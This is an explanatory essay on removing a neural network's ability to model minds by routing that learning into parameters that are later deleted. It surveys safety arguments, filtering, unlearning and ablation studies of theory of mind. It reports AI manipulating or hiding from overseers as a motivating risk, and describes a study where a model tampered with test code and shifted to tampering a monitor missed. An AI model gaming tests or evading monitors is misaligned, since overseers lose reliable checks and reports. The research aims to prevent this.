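# Confining a neural network's modelling of minds to parameters that can be deleted

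## Why remove an AI's model of minds, and what deleting parameters means

What people write often depends on what somebody believes, wants or intends, so a neural network that learns to predict text well probably has to represent those things to some degree. Mind-modelling means representing what another agent (a person, a user, another AI) believes, wants or intends, and using that to predict or influence the agent. Psychologists study a closely related ability called theory of mind, which means attributing mental states to others.

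Some AI safety researchers have argued that a powerful AI would be safer with little ability to model minds. It could know a great deal about matter and machines, and do valuable work with that knowledge, while understanding very little about the people who run it. One conceivable way to build such an AI is to let a network learn mind-modelling along with everything else, steer that learning into a marked set of parameters, and then delete them. Researchers have tried this method on topics such as virology and biology, on Spanish, and on reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. None of those experiments targeted mind-modelling, so they are relevant to it only by analogy. The analogy may be poor, since text about viruses is much easier to pick out than text that depends on somebody's beliefs.

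### The case for an AI that does not model minds

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that its designers have kept from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to the school of psychology that described behaviour without reference to inner states.

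The restriction is meant to make it harder for an AI to manipulate its programmers, because it would understand them poorly. It would also make the AI less likely to commit what the entry calls mindcrime. A system that predicts people by simulating them in enough detail might create sentient simulations, then mistreat or discard them as a by-product of ordinary prediction. Yudkowsky worries about this both for models of humans and for the system's other internal processes. He would also keep the AI from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations. His concern is roughly that a detailed model of a far more capable mind could end up influencing the system that runs it. The restriction might also make self-improvement somewhat harder for the AI.

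Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and Yudkowsky thinks this would suffice for some achievements large enough to change the course of events. This makes the restriction attractive, because most restrictions that make an AI safer also make it too weak to matter. But he says the designers would still have to solve most of the other safety problems, including corrigibility, the property of letting humans correct the system or switch it off. He also calls the restriction very severe. It would rule out obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value, and someone would need a reliable way to notice every time the system modelled a human or anything humans had partly shaped, which includes nearly everything in a city.

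An unsigned reply on the same Arbital page is blunter. Its writer doubts that anyone would accept so large a loss of ability for the sake of safety, short of extraordinary coordination. The writer also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people. A system like that has something deeply wrong with it, which will probably cause trouble by some other route. I̶t̶

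 is a strong objection to anyone who treats the restriction as a cure. It has less force if the restriction only buys a margin of safety while other methods remain imperfect.

Kumar and Garrabrant had a margin of that kind in mind in *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay announced in the *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their main argument is that an audit of an AI's work is better evidence of quality when the AI has no model of the auditors. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and engineers inspect the design before it is built. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about the engineers, a design that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good design. If the AI also has a model of what engineers approve of, the design may look good because the AI found what pleases them.

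Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good and that every good design passes inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, a design that passes is good about 91 per cent of the time. If skill at pleasing inspectors raises that one in ten to eight in ten, the figure drops to about 56 per cent, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They concede that a weaker form of the problem remains even if the AI has no model of humans, because engineers who keep rejecting flawed designs and debugging the system slowly select for designs that fool them.

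They also worry that a bug seems likely to do more harm in a system that knows a lot about people. Getting the sign wrong in an objective about human preferences is worse than doing so in one about puzzles, because the opposite of what people want can be very bad. A good psychological model also makes it much easier for a system to hide its activity from overseers or manipulate them. They add the risk of mindcrime and the chance that a model of humans, who are agents, gives rise to agent-like subsystems with their own aims, though they think modelling humans increases this last risk only a little.

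Against all this they set the difficulty of doing without. It is unclear how to put a system that knows nothing of human preferences to good use, or how to turn a vague request into an exact specification without some idea of what the requester meant. A transit system is for people, so the task itself carries facts about people, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever set it. Some jobs may simply go best when the system models humans. I take the leakage to be the most serious of these for any attempt at deletion,

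 because it makes removal a matter of degree: whatever remains in the network will still hold some knowledge of humans.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that developers might train an AI in a computer-generated virtual environment, where it would be much less likely to develop models of humans than if it were trained on human text and video. Large language models instead learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the remaining options are to filter that writing or to remove the ability to model humans.

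In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the steer-and-delete method, Turner (2024) said that an AI that learns to help with machine-learning research might also learn to model human psychology as part of its general picture of the world. He would like to have the help without the thinking about "how to game us". Penalising the ability could backfire, he argued, by giving the network an incentive to keep the ability but hide it, so he proposed letting the network learn it and controlling where in the network that learning happens. The talk demonstrated this only on children's stories about trees and an agent that moves around a small grid, and the method has yet to be tested on human psychology.

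### Weights, layers and deletion

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. A forward pass is one run of the calculation. In a language model, it starts with text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and ends with a probability for every token that might come next.

Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The loss measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient then records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient, working backwards from the loss. An update moves every weight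 a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Training repeats this for each batch of text. Under this simple rule, a weight whose gradient is zero doesn't change. Gradient routing uses this by setting chosen gradients to zero on chosen examples, so that those examples change only some parts of the network.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token in the text, and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream, and the layers add to it without overwriting it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so that a pronoun can pick up the name it stands for. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately and consists of many neurons. Each neuron reads the stream,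 computes a single number from it, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. If x is the stream, a₁ the number that the first neuron computes and v₁ the vector that it adds, then in a simple MLP

new x = x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Ablation means deleting parameters or setting them to zero. Ablating the second neuron removes the term a₂v₂ from the sum and leaves the formula for every other term the same. Attention heads also add their outputs to the stream, so an engineer can remove one in much the same way.

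Deletion is therefore easy, but it may do a lot of damage. Nothing in ordinary training favours gathering one capability into a few terms of the sum, and later layers come to depend on the outputs of earlier ones. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Turner's talk, reports such damage even from deleting a region reserved for virology in a model of 0.7 billion parameters. The deletion raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. Brief further training reduced the increase on web pages to 0.03.

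In experiments of this kind, the developer divides the training examples into forget data, which are examples of the capability to be removed, and retain data, which are all the others. For mind-modelling, a story in which the reader must keep track of a character's mistaken belief would be forget data, and a page on steel alloys would be retain data. Much text falls somewhere between these two examples. The designated parameters are the weights that the developer chooses in advance to hold the capability and later deletes.

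### Three ways to be rid of a capability

Data filtering leaves the forget data out of training, and its great advantage is durability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on that kind of material, as an attacker might. The models were substantially resistant to this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. This matters for mind-modelling too, because a system that interacts with people may rebuild some of what it lacks from those interactions.

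Filtering is limited by inaccurate labels. A filter has to find nearly all of the forget data, and one that strict also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of its target only at a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering for mind-modelling would presumably waste far more text, because beliefs and aims run through fiction, news, history and correspondence. Removing them all might leave a rather small and unusual training set.

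Post-hoc unlearning changes the weights of an already trained model to suppress the capability, which takes less compute than training a new model from scratch. But it tends to hide the capability rather than remove it. Shilov and colleagues applied a well-known method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), to the biology knowledge of a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that was half biology returned the model's loss on biology to the level of an untouched model. A model that had never been trained on biology or its neighbouring subjects needed 350 steps to reach that level.

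Shilov and colleagues also tried the remaining strategy, training the capability into designated parameters and then deleting them. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. After deletion, the model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model.

The strongest reason to prefer designated parameters is that they work even when some labels are missing. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small removable module for each of four specialist subjects and withheld the labels from half of the training data. They measured the knowledge that remained after deletion as the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score means more thorough removal. Deleting modules scored 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering the data.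 This is probably due to absorption, the tendency of a model to learn unlabelled data about the subject to be removed in the designated parameters, even though nothing forces it to. Absorption may be the whole appeal of this strategy for mind-modelling, because it is impractical to label every sentence that depends on what someone thinks.

Confining the modelling of minds to deletable parameters reduces a network's general ability somewhat, and the developer must commit to it before training starts. Shilov and colleagues report that the network learns general knowledge about 6 per cent more slowly. A deeper limit is entanglement, the overlap between the abilities a developer wants to delete and those worth keeping. For example, an assistant models its user's mind when it works out what the user wants from a half-finished request, which is part of its job. Roland and colleagues acknowledge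 that where the overlap is large, a clean separation may be impossible by any method.

These strategies can be combined. *Towards*

 that end, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into extra experts of a mixture-of-experts model (a network with parallel sub-networks and a router that chooses which of them process each token), removes those experts before release, and then applies a light dose of RMU to whatever stayed behind.

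The experiment closest to Turner's worry about penalties tested behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test code. A monitor caught one kind of tampering and missed the others. When the researchers penalised the kind it caught, the model stopped using it but used an undetected kind in about 26 per cent of its attempts. When they instead routed the flagged attempts into removable parameters, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts before those parameters were deleted and almost never afterwards. This supports Turner's preference for controlling where a network learns something over penalising it for showing what it learned. However, tampering with a test function requires no model of the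 person who wrote it, so the experiment doesn't settle whether routing would also work for mind-modelling.

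## Deciding what counts as mind-modelling and labelling the data

Gradient routing needs labels before training starts, so a developer who wants to delete mind-modelling must first decide which examples exercise it. Labelling took little thought for Spanish, but it may be the hardest step for mind-modelling, because the term covers several abilities that appear in text in very different ways. Deleting one could leave the others intact.

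### Four candidates for removal

Factual knowledge of psychology, such as the finding that people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, is the easiest to label. It appears in textbooks, journal articles and encyclopedia entries, and a developer could search for it much as others have searched for virology. But deleting it would probably achieve little, since people understood one another long before psychology textbooks existed.

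Small children can keep track of what characters believe. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this skill. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll, Ann, moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. Children typically manage this between the ages of three and five. Novels, court reports and histories are full of passages that require the same skill.

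A false belief is fairly easy to spot in such a passage, but a true one leaves no trace, because if nobody had moved the marble, a reader could predict where Sally will look from the marble's position alone. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) suspect in *On Emergent Social World Models* that everyday language offers more evidence about true beliefs than about false ones. If so, passages about false beliefs, which are the clearest examples, are a small and unusual part of a network's training data.

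An assistant also has to infer the state of the person it is talking to, such as whether she is a beginner, whether she is losing patience, and what she actually wants. Chat transcripts are easy to pick out, but a language model starts learning this skill from other text. It learns by predicting what a writer will put next, and it can do this better if it has picked up what the writer knows and whom the writer is addressing. For example, a page on steel alloys for apprentices continues differently from one for metallurgists. So even text that looks like pure retain data teaches a network something about minds, and searching by topic won't identify that text.

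Predicting an opponent in a game looks much easier to label, because a developer usually knows which data are records of games. How much mind-modelling those records contain depends on the game. In chess, both players see the whole board, and a program can get very far by searching for the best reply. But a poker player has to estimate what the others hold and what they think she holds.

The safety arguments for removal are mostly about an AI that models its overseers. This is closest to inferring a user's state and, if the AI's aims conflict with its overseers', to predicting an opponent. Psychology textbooks are the least relevant to these arguments, but only they resemble the topics that researchers have removed successfully. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They offered this to explain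 why filtering worked for their biological text when other researchers got disappointing results from filtering out toxic text. Following a character's or user's beliefs is neither precise knowledge nor confined to a few documents. The explanation is a conjecture about filtering, and gradient routing might do better, but it gives some reason to doubt that success with virology will carry over to mind-modelling.

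### How finely the target can divide

Psychologists have divided theory of mind into much narrower abilities. Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed 830 studies and found 220 tests for children under six. They sorted what the tests measure into seven categories and 39 sub-abilities, and called the result Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS).

| Category | Sub-abilities | An example | Share of studies that tested it |
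|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 8 | People may hide what they feel | 24% |
| Desires | 4 | Two people may want different things | 21% |
| Intentions | 5 | The same act can come from different intentions | 4% |
| Percepts | 4 | Another person may have a different view of a scene | 12% |
| Knowledge | 4 | Someone who did not look may not know | 20% |
| Beliefs | 7 | Someone who missed a change may hold an outdated belief | 76% |
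| Non-literal communication | 7 | Someone may lie to spare another's feelings | 4% |

A developer could in principle choose which categories on this list to remove. An assistant that could model percepts and the simpler emotions, but not beliefs and intentions, might still notice that a user cannot see the diagram it is describing. In practice, the categories overlap. In one test, an elephant called Ella is pleased to see a can of her favourite drink because she does not know that someone has swapped the contents. To say how Ella feels, a child has to combine a desire, a false belief and an emotion. Beaudoin and colleagues classified the test under beliefs, as the best fit. A developer who gave each passage a single label would constantly face the same choice, and would send much emotional understanding to the designated parameters along with the beliefs.

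The list also leaves out the abilities that worry safety researchers most. Beaudoin and colleagues wanted tests of theory of mind itself, so they excluded tests of cooperation, manipulation and strategic decision-making, which build on it. They also excluded simpler abilities, such as reading a facial expression or concluding from black clothes at a cemetery that people are sad. This lower boundary is unclear even on paper, because the emotional sub-ability with the most tests is inferring how someone feels from a situation that typically causes that feeling, which is not obviously different from the cemetery case. ATOMS is therefore more useful as a list of component abilities than as a specification of what to delete, and a developer worried about manipulation would have to add it to the list.

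Tsvilodub and colleagues used ATOMS to sort existing tests of language models, and supplied some of the labels themselves. They acknowledge that they had few annotations and that ambiguity in the tests may have made the annotations noisy. Researchers had written these tests specifically to measure theory of mind, so ordinary sentences would presumably be harder to classify.

### The boundary with world knowledge

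A developer who settles on beliefs and desires still faces the problem that nobody reasons about them in the abstract. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a computer model that Baker and colleagues published in 2017. The model takes in a cartoon of a hungry graduate student walking around a campus looking for food trucks. It infers from her path which food she prefers and where she thought the trucks were parked, and its answers closely match people's judgements.

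Some of the code clearly belongs to a theory of mind, such as the procedures for updating a belief and for choosing actions more or less rationally. Other procedures, mixed in with these, compute the walking distance between two parking spots or encode the fact that people cannot walk through brick walls. Chandra and colleagues see no clear boundary between the theory of mind and what they call "the theory of parking spots".

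The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the general difficulty in 1983. Any fact may be relevant to what someone should believe, so it is hard to see how a self-contained part of the mind could work that out. In a detective story, for example, whether a suspect is lying may depend on a seemingly unrelated fact, such as the time of high tide. Similarly, a model must include walls and distances to predict the student's route, so it cannot be a model of theory of mind alone.

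Chandra and colleagues answer that a theory of mind is better understood as a programming language than as a program. Their example is memo, a language for modelling social reasoning that has keywords such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". To rebuild the food-truck model, a programmer first describes the campus in Python, a general-purpose language. The programmer then writes a few lines of memo specifying that the student knows where she is, wants food, and takes the step most likely to lead to it. The rules for updating beliefs and choosing actions are in memo's compiler, the software that turns memo code into something a computer can run. Every memo model uses the same compiler, which contains no facts about the campus, such as its parking spots. On this account, the compiler is the theory of mind, and knowledge of the world comes from outside it as needed.

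The researchers also built a small demonstration in which a large language model, DeepSeek v4, writes the memo code. In one example, Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at one of the University of California's campuses, and the model is asked whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. It listed the campuses, estimated how attractive driving, taking the train and flying would be for each, and wrote a memo program, which returned the answer that he probably doesn't. When asked whether Dartmouth or Yale is the quicker drive from Boston, the model wrote plain Python without memo.

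This answers Fodor well and is mildly encouraging for deletion. If a neural network contained something like the compiler, a developer could delete it and keep the parking spots. But people designed memo to have a clean boundary, and training on text doesn't push a network to form the same one. The demonstration also leaves a good deal of mind-modelling outside the compiler. The language model worked out from the story that Travis knew where his friend studied, and it also supplied the estimates of what travellers prefer. Deleting only the compiler would leave both abilities in place.

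The proposal also doesn't help much with labels, because no text contains the compiler by itself. A passage that exercises theory of mind is always about particular people and things, such as a student and some food trucks. Labelling the passage as forget data also sends what the model learns about food trucks to the designated parameters.

### Documents, sentences and tokens

Labelling smaller units of text reduces this problem. O'Brien and colleagues labelled whole documents, which takes little effort and works acceptably when a document has one subject. But almost any novel contains a mistaken belief somewhere, so a strict rule applied to whole documents would put nearly all fiction in the forget data.

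The best evidence for finer labels comes from an experiment on filtering medical text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving nearby subjects such as biology. They trained models of 521 million parameters on text with between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens removed, either as whole documents or as single tokens. When both methods had made models equally worse at predicting medical text, the models trained with token-level filtering were better at biology.

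In the largest models tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss on medical text to what an unfiltered model would reach with about a thirtieth of the training compute. Token filtering raised it to what an unfiltered model would reach with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

An older result helps explain why small units of text matter. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English documents, but it learned basic French from the sentence or two that some of them happened to include. To prevent this, a document filter would have had to discard every English page that contained any French.

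The tokens to remove from a medical article are mostly medical terms, but mental content is harder to identify from individual words. Tsvilodub and colleagues used short stories to find the parts of a network that respond to theory of mind. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer, and the reader must say where Tom will look first. The token that depends on Tom's belief is "bowl", which in most other sentences only names a container. Cloud and colleagues routed their virology text token by token without regard to the surrounding words, which was good enough for virology but would be useless for mental content.

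Another of their items shows how finely the data may need to be divided. Nora has 20 euros to share with Ben and means to offer him half, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. One version ends by asking what Ben believes about Nora, the other by asking how much money Ben now has. The story is identical in both, and only the question about Ben's belief requires a model of his mind. A label on the whole passage would treat both versions alike. With token labels, a developer could route the answer about Ben's belief and let the rest of the passage train the whole network as usual.

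Labelling individual tokens is expensive and probably unreliable, since it often takes several tokens to express a belief. Labelling sentences is a reasonable compromise. One language model with a dedicated social-reasoning expert was trained on data that GPT-4o had labelled sentence by sentence.

### Keywords, classifiers and doubtful cases

O'Brien and colleagues combined three ways of producing labels. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, which gave a list of 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". They flagged any document containing two or more of these terms, which was about 8 per cent of the main training documents. Their stricter version discarded every flagged document, while the less strict one passed them to a small classifier trained partly on about 75,000 web documents labelled by Llama.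 The whole procedure added less than 1 per cent to the training compute, even in the version that used the most.

The keyword stage works for a word like "filoviruses" because people rarely use it except to discuss the viruses. A keyword list for mind-modelling would flag text it shouldn't and miss text it should catch. People often write "think" and "want" when no mind is at issue, as in "I think the shop shuts at six", which is about opening hours. The list would also miss "Tom looked in the bowl", which can involve modelling Tom's mind but contains no mental word.

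A language model acting as judge could apply a more specific test, such as whether a reader who knew all the physical facts, but nothing about what anyone believed or wanted, could have predicted the sentence. The judge would then label the example of Tom and his keys as mind-modelling. It would correctly exclude another item from Tsvilodub and colleagues, in which a transit agency changes a departure time and the old printed schedules stay in circulation, because a schedule can be wrong much as Tom is but has no mind. The judge would still miss true beliefs, for the same reason human readers do. Running a large judge over a whole training set would cost far too much, so a developer would probably have it label a sample and train a small classifier on the answers.

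A filter must either keep or drop each doubtful document, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to drop them. In the gentler version of their filter, a classifier rejected any suspect document that it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed about 5 per cent of the documents from the final stage of training. Another version used a threshold of 0.5 and removed about 2 per cent.

With gradient routing, a developer can also leave uncertain data unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues divide their data into forget, retain and unlabelled groups. They put whatever the classifier is unsure about into the unlabelled group, which trains the whole network in the normal way. The confident labels need not cover much of the data. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, they knew the language of every story but marked only a quarter of the English ones as retain data. For mind-modelling,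 a developer could label the clearest false-belief stories and the driest technical pages, and leave the rest unlabelled. But the unlabelled data would then include most of what people write, so the outcome would depend heavily on absorption.

### What the errors cost

A filter's recall is the share of the forget data that it catches, and its precision is the share of what it flags that really is forget data. Shilov and colleagues quote 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision for the biology classifier, but in the original paper those figures are for the keyword list. They were measured per document, on a test set that was about 36 per cent hazardous. Many of the harmless documents were biology papers, or web pages that the list had already flagged. Precision on ordinary text could therefore be quite different, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

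Take 1 billion tokens, of which 10 per cent are forget data, and apply those two figures:

caught = 0.98 × 100 million = 98 million

flagged = 98 million ÷ 0.44 ≈ 223 million

wrongly flagged ≈ 223 million − 98 million = 125 million

missed = 100 million − 98 million = 2 million

The filter flags more than a fifth of the text, including about 14 per cent of the 900 million harmless tokens.

Mental content may make up much more than a tenth of ordinary writing. Suppose it makes up half, and the filter still catches 98 per cent of it and wrongly flags 14 per cent of the rest. The filter now flags about 559 million tokens and misses 10 million. Precision rises to 88 per cent, but only 441 million tokens remain unflagged. This text is supposed to be free of mind-modelling, yet the missed tokens make up 2.3 per cent of it, about nine times the previous 0.26 per cent.

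The kind of text a filter wrongly flags matters as well as the amount. A biology filter probably makes most of its mistakes on harmless text about biology and medicine, so the damage stays within a few neighbouring subjects. A filter for mental content would wrongly flag stories, conversations, news and advice, from which a network learns how households, shops and governments work. With either filtering or gradient routing, the finished network would lack much of that knowledge.

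Missed examples may also do more harm here than in a subject like virology. A page about one virus teaches a model mainly about that virus, which is little help to an attacker who needs a different one. Every story in which somebody acts on a mistaken belief teaches the same general lesson, and at 100 tokens a story, 2 million missed tokens would contain 20,000 examples of it. GPT-2 learned some French from the small amount that filtering had left in its training data, which suggests that a little data can be enough for a general skill, although learning a language is rather different from learning to model minds.

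A classifier is most likely to miss passages in which nobody mentions a mental state, and skilled flattery and manipulation tend to be like that. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter medical text effectively if the developer sets it to flag more and has enough compute for training. A developer who did the same for mental content could soon be flagging most of the text. A more promising option is absorption, which depends on how the network responds to the missed examples during training.

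## Checking whether ordinary language models keep theory of mind in a separable place

Confining theory of mind to deletable parameters would rely less on absorption if ordinary training already gathered it in one part of a network. A developer can check this on existing models before paying to train a special one. Several groups have tried, mostly with a method borrowed from brain research. Their results conflict, partly because their methods differ and partly because they count different tasks as social reasoning.

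### How a localizer works

Neuroscientists look for the brain regions behind theory of mind by scanning people while they read two kinds of story. In a false-belief story, somebody is mistaken about something. In a false-photograph story, a photograph, map or text is out of date, such as an old transit schedule. Regions that respond more strongly to false-belief stories are candidates for theory of mind. Researchers call the two contrasting sets of stories a localizer.

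In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models ten false-belief stories and ten control stories from an existing brain study. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a game at 3–3 because they expect rain to stop it, and the game ends 5–3 while they are on the way home. The model must say whether they believe the score is 5–3 when they arrive. One control story is about books describing a country's prosperity that were written shortly before a plague ruined its economy.

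The researchers ran each story through a model and recorded the running vector after every layer. They treated each position in the vector, at each layer, as a separate unit. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They averaged each unit's value over the tokens of a story and then computed Welch's t, which compares the gap between the two kinds of story with the scatter within each kind:

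t = (mean for belief stories − mean for photograph stories) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is the variance among stories of one kind and n is the number of those stories, which is ten. The researchers ranked the units by t, set the top 1 per cent to zero, and gave the damaged model a theory-of-mind test. They also ran the test with an equal number of randomly chosen units set to zero, using three different random selections.

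The random comparison is essential because zeroing any 1,310 units may hurt a model. Zeroing the selected units is evidence that theory of mind has a separate place only if it harms theory of mind more than zeroing random units does. A developer who wants to delete the capability also needs the damage to other capabilities to be small.

Twenty stories are very few for ranking so many units. Even if no unit responded to beliefs, about 1 per cent of them would still show a difference that is significant at the 1 per cent level in a t-test. The researchers selected the top 1 per cent, so many of those units may be there by chance. Others may respond to some irrelevant difference between the stories, such as how often they mention people.

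### Ablating the selected units

The method works well for language itself. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared how units in ten models responded to sentences and to strings of made-up words. Zeroing the 1 per cent of units that most favoured sentences badly damaged all ten models' language abilities. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged models produced gibberish, while models with randomly chosen units zeroed could usually still finish the sentence.

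The results for theory of mind were much less consistent. The test was ToMi, a set of 620 short stories in which somebody moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. Of the ten models tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters, only four showed signs of a specialized set of units. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 81 to 65 per cent without the selected units and to 77 per cent without random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, it fell from 82 to 77 per cent without the selected units and to 47 per cent without random ones.

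Four of the six models without specialization are weak evidence either way, because they had little ability to lose. Before anything was removed, they got about half of the two-choice false-belief questions right, or fewer.

The most suggestive result came from zeroing 2 per cent of Mistral-7B's units, which cut its accuracy on false-belief questions from 79 to 40 per cent but raised its accuracy on true-belief questions from 66 to 72 per cent. We would expect this if the model could no longer account for a character's absence and simply gave the object's current location. But any shift towards naming the object's latest location would produce the same scores.

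Two of the same researchers then took part in a larger study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The team used the same kind of localizer, again with ten stories of each type, but gave the language models three theory-of-mind tests instead of one. As a second comparison, they removed the units least active on the task. Removing the units selected by the localizer did not lower scores significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones.

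Jamaa and colleagues also selected units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. Removing these units impaired performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the supposed theory-of-mind units, which were selected with belief stories. The arithmetic contrast may find units that the models use for any difficult question.

Tsvilodub and colleagues suspected that the earlier localizers were too small. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 items modelled on four brain studies of hidden beliefs, speakers' intentions, economic games and moral responsibility. They built eight localizers from these items and applied them to 20 models. Each time, they removed at most 1 per cent of the units, and as a control they removed an equal number of the units that responded least to the contrast.

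Averaged over all language models and localizers, ablating the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the paper's statistical model, only 0.06 more than ablating the control units. If that scale is log-odds, as is usual for this type of statistical model, a language model that started at 65 per cent would lose about 6 percentage points, only about 1.4 of them because of which units were chosen.

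Most of this extra effect came from two of the four sets of items, those about hidden beliefs and those about economic games. The game items, such as the one about Nora's glitched offer, make the strictest comparison because only the question differs, so it is encouraging that the effect survived there. However, the researchers also tested entity tracking, which means following where things are as they move during a story. In the models they checked, removing the units selected with these two sets lowered performance on entity tracking about as much as on theory of mind. The units may therefore be used to keep track of a situation, whether or not it involves anyone's beliefs.

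### Beliefs and indirect meaning

That study mainly set out to compare theory of mind with pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut, and a listener who understands this has inferred what the speaker wants. If a network uses the same parameters for both skills, deleting one skill would also delete the other.

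Tsvilodub and colleagues first compared the test scores of 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models that did well on 22 theory-of-mind datasets tended to do well on 16 pragmatics datasets, with a correlation of 0.68. This proves little by itself, because better models tend to be better at most things. But after controlling for model size and fine-tuning, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language did.

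The ablation results were consistent with this. Removing the units selected for theory of mind lowered pragmatics scores by 0.30 on the same scale, 0.07 more than the control ablation did, and this excess was almost the same as for theory of mind. Scores on the general language tests did not clearly fall, but the estimated difference was too uncertain to establish that pragmatics suffered more than general language. Removing the units selected by the localizer built from speakers' intentions, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did no more damage than its control, a result the researchers call puzzling.

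The evidence suggests that theory of mind shares parameters with other abilities, which would make it hard to remove without harming them. An assistant without theory of mind might also miss hints, irony and polite requests.

### Neurons shared by social tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of natural separation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models of between 24 and 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They examined MLP neurons, which a developer could delete along with their weights. The localizer studies instead examined positions in the running vector. Many neurons and attention heads write to each position, so no position has its own set of weights.

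They also chose neurons differently. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. In one pair, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model must say whether he believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. A technique called attribution patching then gives each neuron a score:

score = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × gradient

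The gradient measures how strongly the neuron's value affects the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron with values of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.4, which estimates how much of that preference would disappear if the neuron took its alternative value. A neuron that responds to the difference between the two problems but doesn't affect the answer scores zero, although an ordinary localizer would select it.

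For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, out of those with positive scores. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of their neurons on average, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0 per cent. To test whether the shared neurons mattered, the researchers ran a model on one task and set the neurons selected for another task to the values those neurons would have had on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not.

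Social reasoning was the weakest of the four domains:

| Domain of the selected neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

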